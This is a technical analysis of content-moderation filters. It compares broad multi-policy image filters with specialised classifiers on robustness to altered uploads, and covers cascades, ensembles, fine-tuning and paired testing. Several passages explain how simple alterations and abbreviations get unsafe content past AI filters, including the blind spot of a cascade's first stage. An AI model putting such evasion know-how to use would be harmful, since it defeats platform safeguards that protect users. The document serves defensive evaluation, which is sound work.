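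Sharing the false-alarm budget does more harm to categories that the model recognises poorly. Suppose self-harm pictures have a mean score of 3 instead of 4. A classifier for self-harm alone could use the whole budget and would have a recall of 75%. If self-harm were one of eleven categories sharing the budget equally, its recall would be 45%, and 71% of the self-harm pictures flagged would get through after alteration. If the operator gave self-harm half of the budget and split the rest among the other ten categories, recall for self-harm would rise to 66%, while recall for each of the others would fall from 81% to 76%.

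Assuming that the categories make mistakes independently makes the loss of robustness from covering more policies look close to its maximum. A harmless beach photograph might set off both the nudity and "suggestive" categories, but it would count as only one false alarm. If all eleven categories made their mistakes on exactly the same pictures, the threshold could stay at 2.33 and the extra coverage would not reduce robustness. Real filters presumably fall between these two cases.

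The same problem arises when a platform runs several specialised classifiers. Eleven separate classifiers, each with a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, would together flag 10.5% of harmless pictures. To bring the total back to 1%, the platform would have to raise their thresholds, just as it would for a general filter. The problem therefore comes from covering more policies, whichever type of filter the platform uses. It is a disadvantage of a general filter only when that filter replaces a smaller set of classifiers and the platform doesn't allow more false alarms.

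### How often another category catches the picture

The example assumes that only the right category can catch an unsafe picture. If every unsafe picture broke two rules equally clearly, and the two scores varied independently, the eleven-category filter would have a recall of 96% and an attack success rate of 27%, which would reverse most of the loss from adding categories.

Results from a text filter suggest that real overlap is much smaller. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a filter with 14 category scores, tested with total false positives held at 5%. The score for the correct category caught 75.3% of harmful requests, and counting a flag from any of the 14 categories raised this to 78.6%. The other 13 categories caught only about 13% of the requests that the correct one missed. For harmful responses, the two figures were 91.5% and 93.2%. Counting all the categories helped most with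 requests involving sexual content and illegal activities, which overlap with neighbouring categories such as sex crimes and fraud.

Overlap between categories hardly helped with self-harm. The self-harm score caught 69 of 93 harmful requests, and the other categories caught one more. For harmful responses, the self-harm score caught 69 of 74, and the other categories caught none of the rest.

These figures may understate how much overlapping categories protect against alterations. They measure how often another category caught an item that the correct one missed, but not how many items several categories caught at once. Items with two flags would be the most likely to remain flagged after an alteration. Pictures may also fall under several categories more often than text does, since one photograph can contain a weapon, blood and a naked body.

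The same test shows that a filter can cover many categories and still do well in each. Using only the score for the correct category, *Iris Content Guard* caught more than the best of eight other model configurations in 9 of 14 request categories and 13 of 14 response categories. On self-harm responses, the best alternative caught 38 of the 74.

### Narrow and broad filters on six kinds of picture

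A specialised classifier often detects little or nothing outside its own category, although it may catch some pictures from related categories. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) show this in *SAFEVISION* with six sets of pictures, each covering one kind of unsafe content. They compared their own filter, SafeVision, a fine-tuned multimodal model with 8 billion parameters, against eight smaller classifiers and Microsoft's commercial Azure service. The table gives some of the accuracy scores.

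| Accuracy | Self-harm | Weapons | Sexual content | Cigarettes | Gunmen | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.438 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LAION's detector | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.852 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.151 |
| A violence detector | 0.088 | 0.427 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.389 | 0.843 |
| A weapon detector | 0.000 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.447 | 0.000 |
| Q16 | 0.765 | 0.670 | 0.065 | 0.516 | 0.139 | 0.639 |
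| Azure | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.883 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.611 |
| SafeVision | 0.820 | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.740 | 0.877 |

The zeros are unsurprising, since NudeNet, for example, was not designed to detect cigarettes. The results within the specialised classifiers' own categories are more informative. SafeVision beat the violence detector on violence, the weapon detector on weapons and LAION's detector on sexual content, so a broader model need not be worse at detection when it is also larger and more extensively trained.

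However, the scores seem to leave out false alarms. A filter that never flags anything would still classify every harmless picture correctly, so an accuracy of exactly zero suggests that the sets contained no harmless pictures or that the scoring ignored them. The scores therefore seem to measure recall. SafeVision's narrow lead on violence (0.877 against 0.843) might disappear if both filters had the same false positive rate. Its lead on weapons is large enough that a moderate difference in thresholds is less likely to explain it. The test also used only unaltered pictures, so it bears on how well the filters separate harmful pictures from harmless ones, not on how alterations affect them.

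Xu, Pan and colleagues also compared SafeVision with other multimodal models. The largest version of LlavaGuard scored 0.921 on sexual content and 0.911 on cigarettes, but 0.000 on both self-harm and weapons. The researchers describe the last two as categories LlavaGuard was not trained on, and conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can harm generalisation. This explanation is doubtful, because LlavaGuard's nine categories include both. LlavaGuard may have classified plain pictures of weapons as permitted because of the policy used in the test, or its answers may not have matched the labels. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, averaged 0.835 across the six sets, against 0.891 for SafeVision and 0.362 for LlavaGuard.

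Covering more policies seems to hurt small models more. The clearest evidence is a test on eight new categories, including gambling, fire and bullying, in which each model received a written policy and four examples in words. The 8-billion-parameter version of SafeVision did about as well as general-purpose models, but the 2-billion-parameter version tended to keep using the categories from its training, even when the instruction defined new ones. A small model may have enough capacity to learn a fixed list of harms but not enough to also follow a changing policy.

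The training method also made a difference. Xu, Pan and colleagues wrote six question-and-answer pairs for each training picture because they found that a single pair made the model overfit and lose its ability to follow policies. Fine-tuning can therefore make a general filter narrower even if its policy still covers the same categories.

### Several policies in one instruction

*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared separate and combined policies on the same images. The 13,961 images come from Chinese shopping sites, where sellers disguise prohibited claims about products for purposes such as weight loss and height growth. Their methods include euphemisms, misspellings, emojis and cropped or partly obscured images.

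In the first task, the model received only the rules for one product type, with about five possible labels on average and roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions. In the second, it received a single instruction of about 7,000 tokens covering all six product types and 26 labels. The researchers counted an answer as partly correct if it included at least one right label and fully correct if it matched the right set of labels exactly. The table uses the simpler of two versions of the combined instruction.

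| | Separate: at least partly correct | Separate: fully correct | Combined: at least partly correct | Combined: fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 44.2% | 12.4% | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.5% | 18.9% | 56.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.6% | 25.1% | 64.3% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 27.0% | 64.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.8% | 23.4% | 64.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 22.1% | 70.6% | 54.5% |

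Every model in the table did better with the combined instruction, despite its length. But the researchers had also merged overlapping rules, so this is not strong evidence that covering more policies is harmless. Suppose an advertisement breaks two similar rules and the model detects only one. Its answer is partly correct if the rules have separate labels but fully correct if they share one, although the model has detected nothing more. Merging could therefore explain much of the rise in fully correct answers, which more than doubled for GPT-4o.

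The share of answers with at least one right label is less sensitive to this problem, and it rose less, by 5.7 percentage points for GPT-4o. Merging could have helped on this measure too, because a model can no longer choose the wrong one of two nearly identical labels. Xu, Yang and colleagues conclude that ambiguous rules limit the models more than long instructions or many categories do. That may be right, but the experiment changed all three at once. Using the merged rules for one product type at a time would show how much the extra length and categories hurt performance on their own.

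Adding text without changing the categories shows the effect of length more clearly. The second version of the combined instruction, which included examples of permitted and prohibited content, slightly improved GPT-4o's results but lowered MiniCPM's share of fully correct answers from 43.2% to 36.9%. Similarly, SafeVision's accuracy in its own tests peaked with four written examples and fell with more. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed stable as the number of examples changed. Long policies may therefore be a problem mainly for the small models that would be cheapest for platforms to run on every upload.

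*EVADE-Bench* does not report recall and false positive rates at a fixed threshold. Its disguises mostly affect the meaning or legibility of claims, so it provides little evidence about noise, rotation or colour changes. A model could follow 26 rules perfectly and still fail to recognise a picture with inverted colours.

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two text-only models that classify content against a policy the operator supplies. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's internal test of several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.

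A model can handle each policy well and still have low accuracy across several, so the two low figures don't necessarily mean that either model handles individual policies badly. If an answer counts only when it is right for every policy, a model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would score 48%, assuming independent errors. Both models were also given the same task, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy either would gain from receiving one policy at a time.

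OpenAI's advice about dedicated classifiers is more relevant to whether covering more policies reduces robustness. Maginative reports that, according to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still outperform these reasoning models on complex tasks. The reasoning models are most useful when a platform lacks training data or needs to change its policy quickly. This supports the concern about how much training data each category gets. A platform with years of labelled nudity images may be better off keeping a classifier trained on them, but it won't have one for a new kind of harm.

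### Fixed categories and written policies

Training a large model for moderation can also make it less flexible. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested this on multimodal posts under the rules of the social network Bluesky. It compared Llama Guard 4, a safety model trained on a fixed list of harms, with Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it derives from. Llama Guard did substantially worse than Scout on all four parts of the benchmark when it used its own list, and it still did worse when given Bluesky's policy.

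This is among the closest available comparisons of fixed categories with a general-purpose model, because the two models are related. However, it does not isolate the effect of policy coverage. Llama Guard 4 is much smaller than Llama 4 Scout, and its developers designed it to check conversations with AI systems, not social media posts. The result suggests that a list of categories written for one purpose works poorly for another, which is a different weakness from having too many categories.

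Shieldstral, which accepts written policies, had high recall in the same test but tended to flag too many harmless posts, so its recall alone does not show that it can reliably tell harmful posts from harmless ones.

*Safety-Flag*, a test of text moderation, shows how much models' error rates can differ when their thresholds aren't matched. Among the six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guards it tested, one model flagged 85% of harmless content and another missed 54% of harmful content. The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Rescaling their scores reduced their overconfidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but didn't change any verdict or the order of the scores. Rescaling therefore could not have improved separation, which depends on how well a model ranks harmful content above harmless content.

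Covering more policies does not necessarily require a very large model. *CoPE* (2025) describes a language model with 9 billion parameters that applies written policies and can run on a single consumer graphics card. Across seven areas of harm, it was at least as accurate as leading models about a hundred times its size. Its training used a method designed to produce unambiguous policies and labels, which fits the *EVADE-Bench* finding that clear rules help. Like most of the evidence on written policies, this result comes from tests on unaltered text.

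### OpenAI's dedicated classifier for child abuse images

OpenAI, the company behind omni-moderation, returned to specialisation in November 2026 when it released a classifier that covers only child sexual abuse images. It offers the classifier free to vetted organisations.

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded pictures than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). With fewer false alarms, each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9).

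For example, if the existing tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 100 of them were abusive, the new classifier would flag 520 to find about the same 100. Reviewers would see 420 harmless pictures instead of 900. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a small increase in separation, about 0.25, would halve the false positive rate without losing recall.

These figures do not show that specialisation caused the improvement. Newsroom America does not describe the existing tool, which may also have been a specialised classifier. The new classifier also had better training data, because OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material, and could train and test the model on access-controlled data from past cases. Most developers of general filters have no lawful access to such data, so this category may favour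 a dedicated classifier for reasons that do not apply to nudity or violence.

A company can also train a large pretrained model to detect one kind of image, so a specialised classifier need not be small. OpenAI's model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs, covers the architecture, the training data and the trade-off between precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of target images that are flagged). Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome the card in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* because other providers in the field have not published comparable documents.

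The card also shows that a narrow classifier can have large gaps within its one category. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier flagged about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, against 85% to 90% for the other racial groups listed. Average recall would hide this difference. Covering fewer policies gives developers more time and data for each one, but it does not ensure that the data represents everyone the policy should protect.

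OpenAI still uses other safeguards besides this classifier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a separate system for image generation, in which special-purpose classifiers check requests and uploaded pictures, and a final step checks the generated image against company policies. One product can therefore use both specialised and broad checks.

### An experiment that would isolate coverage

Apparently no published study, even of unaltered pictures, varies policy coverage while keeping the model, the training data and the false positive rate fixed. The idea that covering more policies makes a filter less robust to altered pictures therefore remains a prediction.

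Researchers could run a partial test without training a model. LlavaGuard and UnsafeBench's PerspectiveVision both let the operator choose which categories apply. Researchers could give one of these filters a policy that prohibits only nudity, then the full policy, and adjust the threshold each time so that it flags 1% of the same harmless pictures. They could then alter the same set of nude pictures and compare how many remain flagged under each policy. The model's weights would be identical in both runs, so any difference would come from the longer policy and from sharing the 1% of false alarms among more categories.

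This would not measure the effect of having less training data per category. For that, the team would need to fine-tune several copies of the same pretrained model. One copy would be trained to detect only nudity, and another would be trained on the same nudity examples plus examples from ten other categories. Comparing the two would show whether training on the other categories helps or hinders detecting nudity. A third copy, trained on all eleven categories but with no more examples in total than the first, would show the effect of dividing a fixed number of labelled examples among more categories.

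The most useful results would be the full distributions of scores before and after alteration. With these, the team could measure separately how far covering more policies raised the threshold, how much it changed the separation between harmless and unsafe pictures, and whether it changed how much the alteration lowered the scores. An attack success rate alone combines all three effects, so two filters could have the same rate for different reasons.

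## Combining filters and testing a replacement

A platform can use a general filter alongside its old classifier. It can run both, check several versions of each picture, or use a cheap filter to select pictures for a more expensive one. Alecci and colleagues point out that an uploader can apply simple transformations automatically for almost nothing, while the platform has to pay for repeated checks, extra classifiers and human review.

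### Checking several versions of a picture

Checking rotated and colour-inverted copies of every upload would undo two simple alterations, but each extra version gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless picture. If the platform acts on any flag, f is the false positive rate for one version, and errors on different versions are independent, the rate for m versions is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

With f at 1%, checking four versions gives a total false-positive rate of 3.9%, and checking sixteen gives 14.9%. To keep the total at 1% with four versions, the operator would need to raise the threshold until the rate for each version was about 0.25%. In the worked example on policy coverage, that would lower the one-category filter's recall on any single version from 95% to 88%.

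Errors on different versions are rarely independent, because four copies of a harmless beach photograph all show the same beach. A simple model shows the effect. On a share r of pictures, the filter reaches one verdict that applies to all four versions, and on the rest it judges each version separately. If p is the chance of a flag on one version, the chance of at least one flag is

r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − p)⁴).

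The formula applies to both harmless pictures and altered unsafe ones. The table assumes that the filter, given a single version of a picture, flags 1% of harmless pictures and 50% of altered unsafe ones.

| Pictures with one shared verdict (r) | False positive rate, four versions | Altered unsafe pictures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | 94% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 72% |
| 80% | 1.6% | 59% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 50% |

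When errors are correlated, each extra version therefore adds fewer false alarms but also catches fewer altered pictures. The ideal extra version would change the filter's verdict on altered pictures but not on harmless ones. Reversing a quarter turn or a colour inversion comes close because it restores the original picture, which is impossible with noise.

Requiring flags on two of the four versions would cut the false positive rate from 3.9% to 0.06% if errors were independent, but the rule would miss a rotated picture that the filter recognises only when upright. Averaging the four scores has a similar weakness, since one high score has to outweigh three low ones. Averaging makes more sense when every version is somewhat distorted and none is the original.

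*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) uses averaging to defend against optimised perturbations. The method makes several versions of a picture with random shifts, colour changes, blur and noise. It then adds a small change to each version that pushes CLIP's output away from its possibly corrupted value, and averages the results. On a set of object photographs, CLIP with this defence correctly classified 90.9% of clean pictures and 80.6% of pictures altered by a strong attack. An earlier defence, which used only the uploaded version, did almost as well under a weak attack (78.8% compared with 82.0%) but fell to 26.3% under the strong one. A platform that tested only the weak attack would have seen little difference between the two defences. It would also need to test an attacker who knows about the defence and accounts for it when computing the perturbation.

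The choice of versions can matter more than their number. Some changes to the input restore far more correct answers than others, and *AGC*, another defence for CLIP, exploits this difference. *AGC* (2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 89.2% on eight sets of photographs, compared with 44.8% for the strongest earlier defence of this kind. A platform should measure how many altered pictures a version recovers on its own before running that version on every upload.

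### Running two filters in parallel

A platform can also send every picture to both a specialised classifier and a general filter, and act if either flags it. This can add very little computing time. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) timed several filters on the same graphics card. NudeNet took 35 milliseconds per picture and LlavaGuard took 4,138, so a platform already running LlavaGuard could keep NudeNet for less than 1% more computing time. The main drawback would be NudeNet's additional false alarms.

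The benefit of combining two filters depends on how often they miss the same pictures. If each misses 10% of altered pictures, together they could miss between 0% and 10%. They would miss 1% if their errors were independent.

Studies of language models suggest that assuming independent errors is too optimistic. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had been guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

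To measure how often two filters fail together, a platform should take the pictures that at least one of them misses and calculate the share that both miss. Comparing their wrong answers wouldn't help, because a filter that decides between "safe" and "unsafe" has only one possible wrong answer for each picture. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) includes the equivalent quantity in its measure of shared failure. In that study, groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups, which is a modest gain for a selection from 38 models.

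Majority voting can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Acting whenever any filter flags a picture would catch unsafe pictures that only one filter recognises, but it would also mean acting on every harmless picture that any filter misjudges.

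A shared vision encoder is an obvious reason for two image filters to make the same errors. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found that when CLIP did badly on a type of visual pattern, such as orientation, multimodal models tended to do badly on it too. The link was strong for LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP as their encoder. LAION's detector also uses CLIP, so it would probably add less to a general filter built on CLIP than to one with a different encoder. The large gain from pairing two different models in Google's obfuscation benchmark is a best case, and the calculation did not account for false alarms.

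### Cascades and their blind spots

Running a large model on every upload may be too expensive. In a cascade, a cheap first stage clears most pictures and passes the rest to a larger model, which makes the final decision. The recall of the whole system is

(share of unsafe pictures passed on) × (share of those that the second stage flags).

If the first stage of a cascade forwards 95% of unsafe pictures to a larger model, and the larger model flags 90% of those, the cascade catches about 86%. If an alteration to the pictures reduces the share forwarded to 60%, the cascade catches 54%, even if the alteration has no effect on the larger model. The cascade misses every unsafe picture that the first stage clears, because the larger model never receives it. Running the two filters in parallel avoids this problem, but the larger model then has to check every picture.

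TikTok's *Filter-And-Refine* shows how much computing a cascade can save. The first stage compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and passes on only those that resemble one. Wang and colleagues report that this stage removed 97.5% of traffic before it reached the multimodal model, and that the system used 1.5% of the computing needed to run that model on every video. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, automatic actions rose by 22% to 66%, depending on the violation, and precision across the system improved by 19%.

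These figures do not include the first stage's misses. Wang and colleagues drew their 50,000 test videos from those the first stage had passed on to the second, so the gain in F1 from 36.8% to 61.3% describes only the second stage. They acknowledge that the first stage may miss some videos it should detect. They did not test altered videos.

Alterations could be a particular problem for a first stage that works by resemblance, because they can shift the encoder's output away from that of the known example the upload should match. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how everyday edits, such as compression and changes in brightness or contrast, affect the outputs of six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta, and found that the models were generally not robust. However, the TikTok design is easy to correct, because moderators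 who find a new trick can add an example to the bank without retraining anything.

To estimate how many violations the first stage misses, a platform has to check a random sample of the uploads that stage clears. For example, if the first stage clears 975,000 of every million uploads and reviewers find 10 violations in a sample of 10,000, it is missing roughly 975 violations per million uploads. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be between about 470 and 1,800. Even this estimate would show whether the first stage misses more violations than the second.

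### DoorDash's text cascade

The food-delivery company DoorDash has described such a blind spot in its own system, which checks chat messages between customers and couriers. Pereira reported in *SafeChat*, a conference talk published in August 2026, that the volume exceeds 4 million messages a day. Sending all of them to a large language model would have been expensive and would have delayed each one by 2 to 10 seconds, so DoorDash trained a small classifier to recognise obviously safe messages. The language model scores the rest for qualities such as threat and profanity, and the scores determine the response, which ranges from censoring a swear word to cancelling the order.

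Pereira's two accounts differ on how many messages reach the language model. In the talk, she put the share at less than 10%, or up to 400,000 messages a day. In an earlier company post, *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), she wrote that the small classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave about 8,000 a day at the same volume. She also reported that incidents involving verbal abuse fell by about half, but this compares the periods before and after the launch, so other changes may have contributed.

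DoorDash's system missed abusive messages written with abbreviations because the small classifier cleared them as safe. The language model might have understood them, but they never reached it, so a better language model would not have helped. DoorDash learned of such misses when complaints reached its safety staff. It then collected more examples and retrained the small classifier, which was in its ninth version by the time of the talk.

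DoorDash also moderates more than 200,000 images a day, using a commercial image service as the cheap stage. Before choosing it, the company tested a different service for two weeks by running every image through it without acting on the results. Staff reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the rest, and rejected that service because it raised too many false alarms. Pereira gives no figures for altered images.

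### Choosing what the larger model sees

Operators can reduce a cascade's misses by passing more content to the second stage. A common method is to pass on everything whose score lies within a margin of the first stage's threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for instance, a margin of 0.05 passes on scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 passes on scores from 0 to 0.30. A wider margin misses less but costs more to run, according to *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which concerns text filters. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), another text system, F1 on users' requests rose from 77.4% to 81.1% when the share sent to the larger model grew from 43% to 62%.

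A margin works only for alterations that leave the score near the threshold. If an alteration lowers a picture's score from 0.9 to 0.02, the first stage will clear the picture. A cascade therefore also needs criteria for a second check that do not depend on the first model's score.

KidsNanny, a commercial image filter, has one such rule. It sends any picture in which it detects text to a second stage, even if the first stage classified the picture as safe. The second stage extracts the text and gives it to a language model along with a list of detected objects. In the company's own test on 44 pictures whose harm lay mainly in their text, the full system caught all 25 unsafe pictures, while ShieldGemma 2 caught 21 and LlavaGuard caught 14. KidsNanny also wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 harmless pictures.

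The second stage helped much less with sexual pictures in general. On 1,054 pictures from UnsafeBench, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.4%, while processing time rose from 11.7 to 120 milliseconds. The published rates imply that the first stage caught 608 of the 683 unsafe pictures and the full system 610. The small gain is unsurprising because the language model is not given the picture. If an alteration prevents the first stage from detecting a body, the list passed to the second stage will not include one. Similarly, the rule for text fails when the text detector does not detect the writing.

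### How fine-tuning can weaken a filter

A platform that fine-tunes its own filter can make it more accurate on ordinary pictures but less robust. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to use cues that separate the classes in the new training data. The model may rely less on other cues it learned in pretraining if the new data never requires them, even though they would have helped with unusual pictures.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) measured this by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet and testing it on five related datasets, including sketches, artistic renditions and photographs of objects in varied scenes.

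| CLIP model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on the five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| Only the final layer trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All layers trained | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of original and fully trained weights | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Training all layers gained 10 points on ImageNet but lost nearly 5 on the other sets, while training only the final layer did little damage. This is mildly encouraging for filters that leave the encoder unchanged, such as LAION's detector, although the study did not involve moderation or deliberate evasion.

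The remedy in the last row is simple. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new model uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

with α set to 0.5. It needs no extra computing when the model runs. Wortsman and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the fact that the two models make different mistakes. They studied this in the simpler case where only the final layer had changed, and found that each model tended to be more confident on the kind of picture it handled better. The method requires access to the weights and an original model that can already do the task, so a platform could not use it on a rented filter.

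An ordinary accuracy test may not detect the damage. Wortsman and colleagues found that two training settings whose results differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet could differ by as much as 8 points on the other sets.

In 2026, Cisco found a similar problem in a text model that classified PowerShell scripts, which are lists of commands for Windows computers, as malicious or harmless. It compared a general Llama model with a version trained further in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version was 4.7% more accurate on ordinary scripts. But when Cisco rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, the cybersecurity version missed some that the general model still caught. In one group, changing only the capitalisation of a command made it miss all four examples.

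The trained model often still contained internal evidence that a script was malicious, but its later layers suppressed or reversed it. Changing the instructions fixed one group of misses but created or worsened others. Some of the groups were very small, and changing capital letters has no exact counterpart in pictures. The study is still relevant to moderation because both versions share a base model, so the further training probably caused the difference between them.

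Fine-tuning does not always reduce robustness. PerspectiveVision resisted perturbations better than the model it was fine-tuned from, and training on obfuscated pictures helped in Google's benchmark. Liu, Jiang and their co-authors also propose a form of fine-tuning that makes vision models more robust to everyday edits without making them less useful. The effect seems to depend on the training data, so developers should test the original and fine-tuned models on the same altered pictures before release. They also need to test harmless pictures, because the training that helped a model catch disguised text in SmuggleBench also raised its false positive rate.

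### A fair replacement test

A platform has to test whether a replacement reduces robustness, because the result depends on its own pictures, thresholds and current classifier. It should run both filters on the same pictures. If all the unsafe pictures come from the old classifier's past flags, that classifier starts with perfect recall and the test is biased in its favour. Adding pictures reported by users and random samples checked by people reduces this bias.

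The operator then sets each filter's threshold so that both flag the same share of harmless pictures, a step missing from the 2026 test of commercial services. If a general filter answers only "yes" or "no", the operator may be able to get an adjustable score from the model's raw outputs, as TikTok and Mistral do.

Matching false positive rates takes many harmless pictures. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 gives about 10 false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000 pictures, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. Pereira considers about 1,000 cases a practical limit for careful human labelling, because reviewers who received more began to answer carelessly. But a platform can draw the 10,000 from ordinary uploads and have people check only those that either filter flags, which would be around 200 pictures at a rate of 1% for each filter.

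Next, both filters classify the same pictures, altered at several strengths. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tested multimodal models on general tasks, found that an alteration's nominal severity poorly predicted how much difficulty it caused, and that weaknesses differed between model families. Choosing alterations because they defeat one filter would therefore make that filter look worse than it is. The test should also include altered harmless pictures, because a filter that flagged every grey picture would otherwise appear perfectly robust to greyscale.

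People need to check whether the altered pictures would still serve an uploader's purpose. They should view each picture at the size users would see it, without having seen the original, because knowing what a picture shows makes it easier to recognise. If most viewers cannot identify the prohibited content, the picture should not count as an evasion. MS-SSIM can help select candidates but cannot replace this check.

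The main result is recall on all the unsafe pictures in each category, before and after alteration. An average over categories could rise because the new filter detects weapons, which the old one was not designed to detect, even if the new filter has lower recall on altered nudity. The fairest comparison covers the categories that both filters are meant to detect and reports the new categories separately.

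An average over alterations can also hide how many pictures get through when an uploader tries several. Two filters might each catch 95% of pictures under each of six alterations. If the first always misses the same 5%, an uploader who tries all six gets only those pictures through. If the second misses a different 5% each time, the uploader gets 30% through. A worst-case score like the one in Google's benchmark would be 95% for the first filter and 70% for the second.

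For a cascade, all of these tests have to include the first stage, because testing the large model alone would measure its performance on pictures it might never receive.

### Telling a real loss from chance

Because both filters judge the same pictures, the results come in pairs. In this invented example, each filter has judged 1,000 altered unsafe pictures.

| | New filter catches | New filter misses |
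|---|---|---|
| Old filter catches | 840 | 40 |
| Old filter misses | 20 | 100 |

The old filter's recall is 88% and the new one's is 86%. If we treat these as results from two separate samples, a difference this large in the old filter's favour would arise by chance about 9% of the time, which is weak evidence that the new filter has lower recall.

However, the 940 pictures on which the filters agree contain no information about which is better. Only the other 60 do. If the filters were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance that at least 40 of the 60 would go against the new filter is

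P = [C(60,40) + C(60,41) + … + C(60,60)] / 2⁶⁰ ≈ 0.7%,

where C(60,k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 60. The loss is therefore probably real. Its size is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

The same two recall figures could come from a much less conclusive test. If the old filter alone caught 110 pictures and the new one alone caught 90, recall would still be 88% and 86%, but the chance would be about 9%. A report that gives only recall leaves out how many pictures each filter alone caught, which readers need to tell these cases apart.

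*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, a one-sided version of McNemar's test, to check whether making language models more efficient also makes them less accurate. In one case, accuracy fell by 0.79%. The loss was hard to distinguish from noise when the two scores were treated as independent, but the paired test gave a p-value of about 0.00002.

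The test should use one outcome per picture, such as the filter's worst result across all altered versions. Ten altered versions of 100 pictures are not 1,000 independent cases, because a filter that misses one version is more likely to miss the others. With ten categories and ten alterations, a platform would make 100 comparisons, and about five would show a loss at the usual 5% level even if the filters were equally good. The platform should decide beforehand which comparisons will determine whether it replaces the filter, and how large a loss it would accept in each category.

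### Repeating the test after updates

A platform can use the same kind of table to compare a filter before and after an update. It should first run the unchanged filter twice, because language models can give different answers to the same input even at settings meant to prevent this, as Kübler and colleagues note. The platform should conclude that the filter has become worse only if the update produces clearly more losses than gains. Producing more changes than the repeat run is not enough.

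Retesting can use fewer cases than the original test. Kübler and colleagues recommend leaving out cases whose result is unlikely to change, and this let them cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative cases. For a filter, the omitted cases would mainly be pictures that scored far from the threshold both before and after alteration. The smaller set can reveal a loss in performance but cannot give the filter's overall recall. It also contains only alterations that the platform already knows about, so each round needs some recent evasions from user reports and random checks of cleared uploads.
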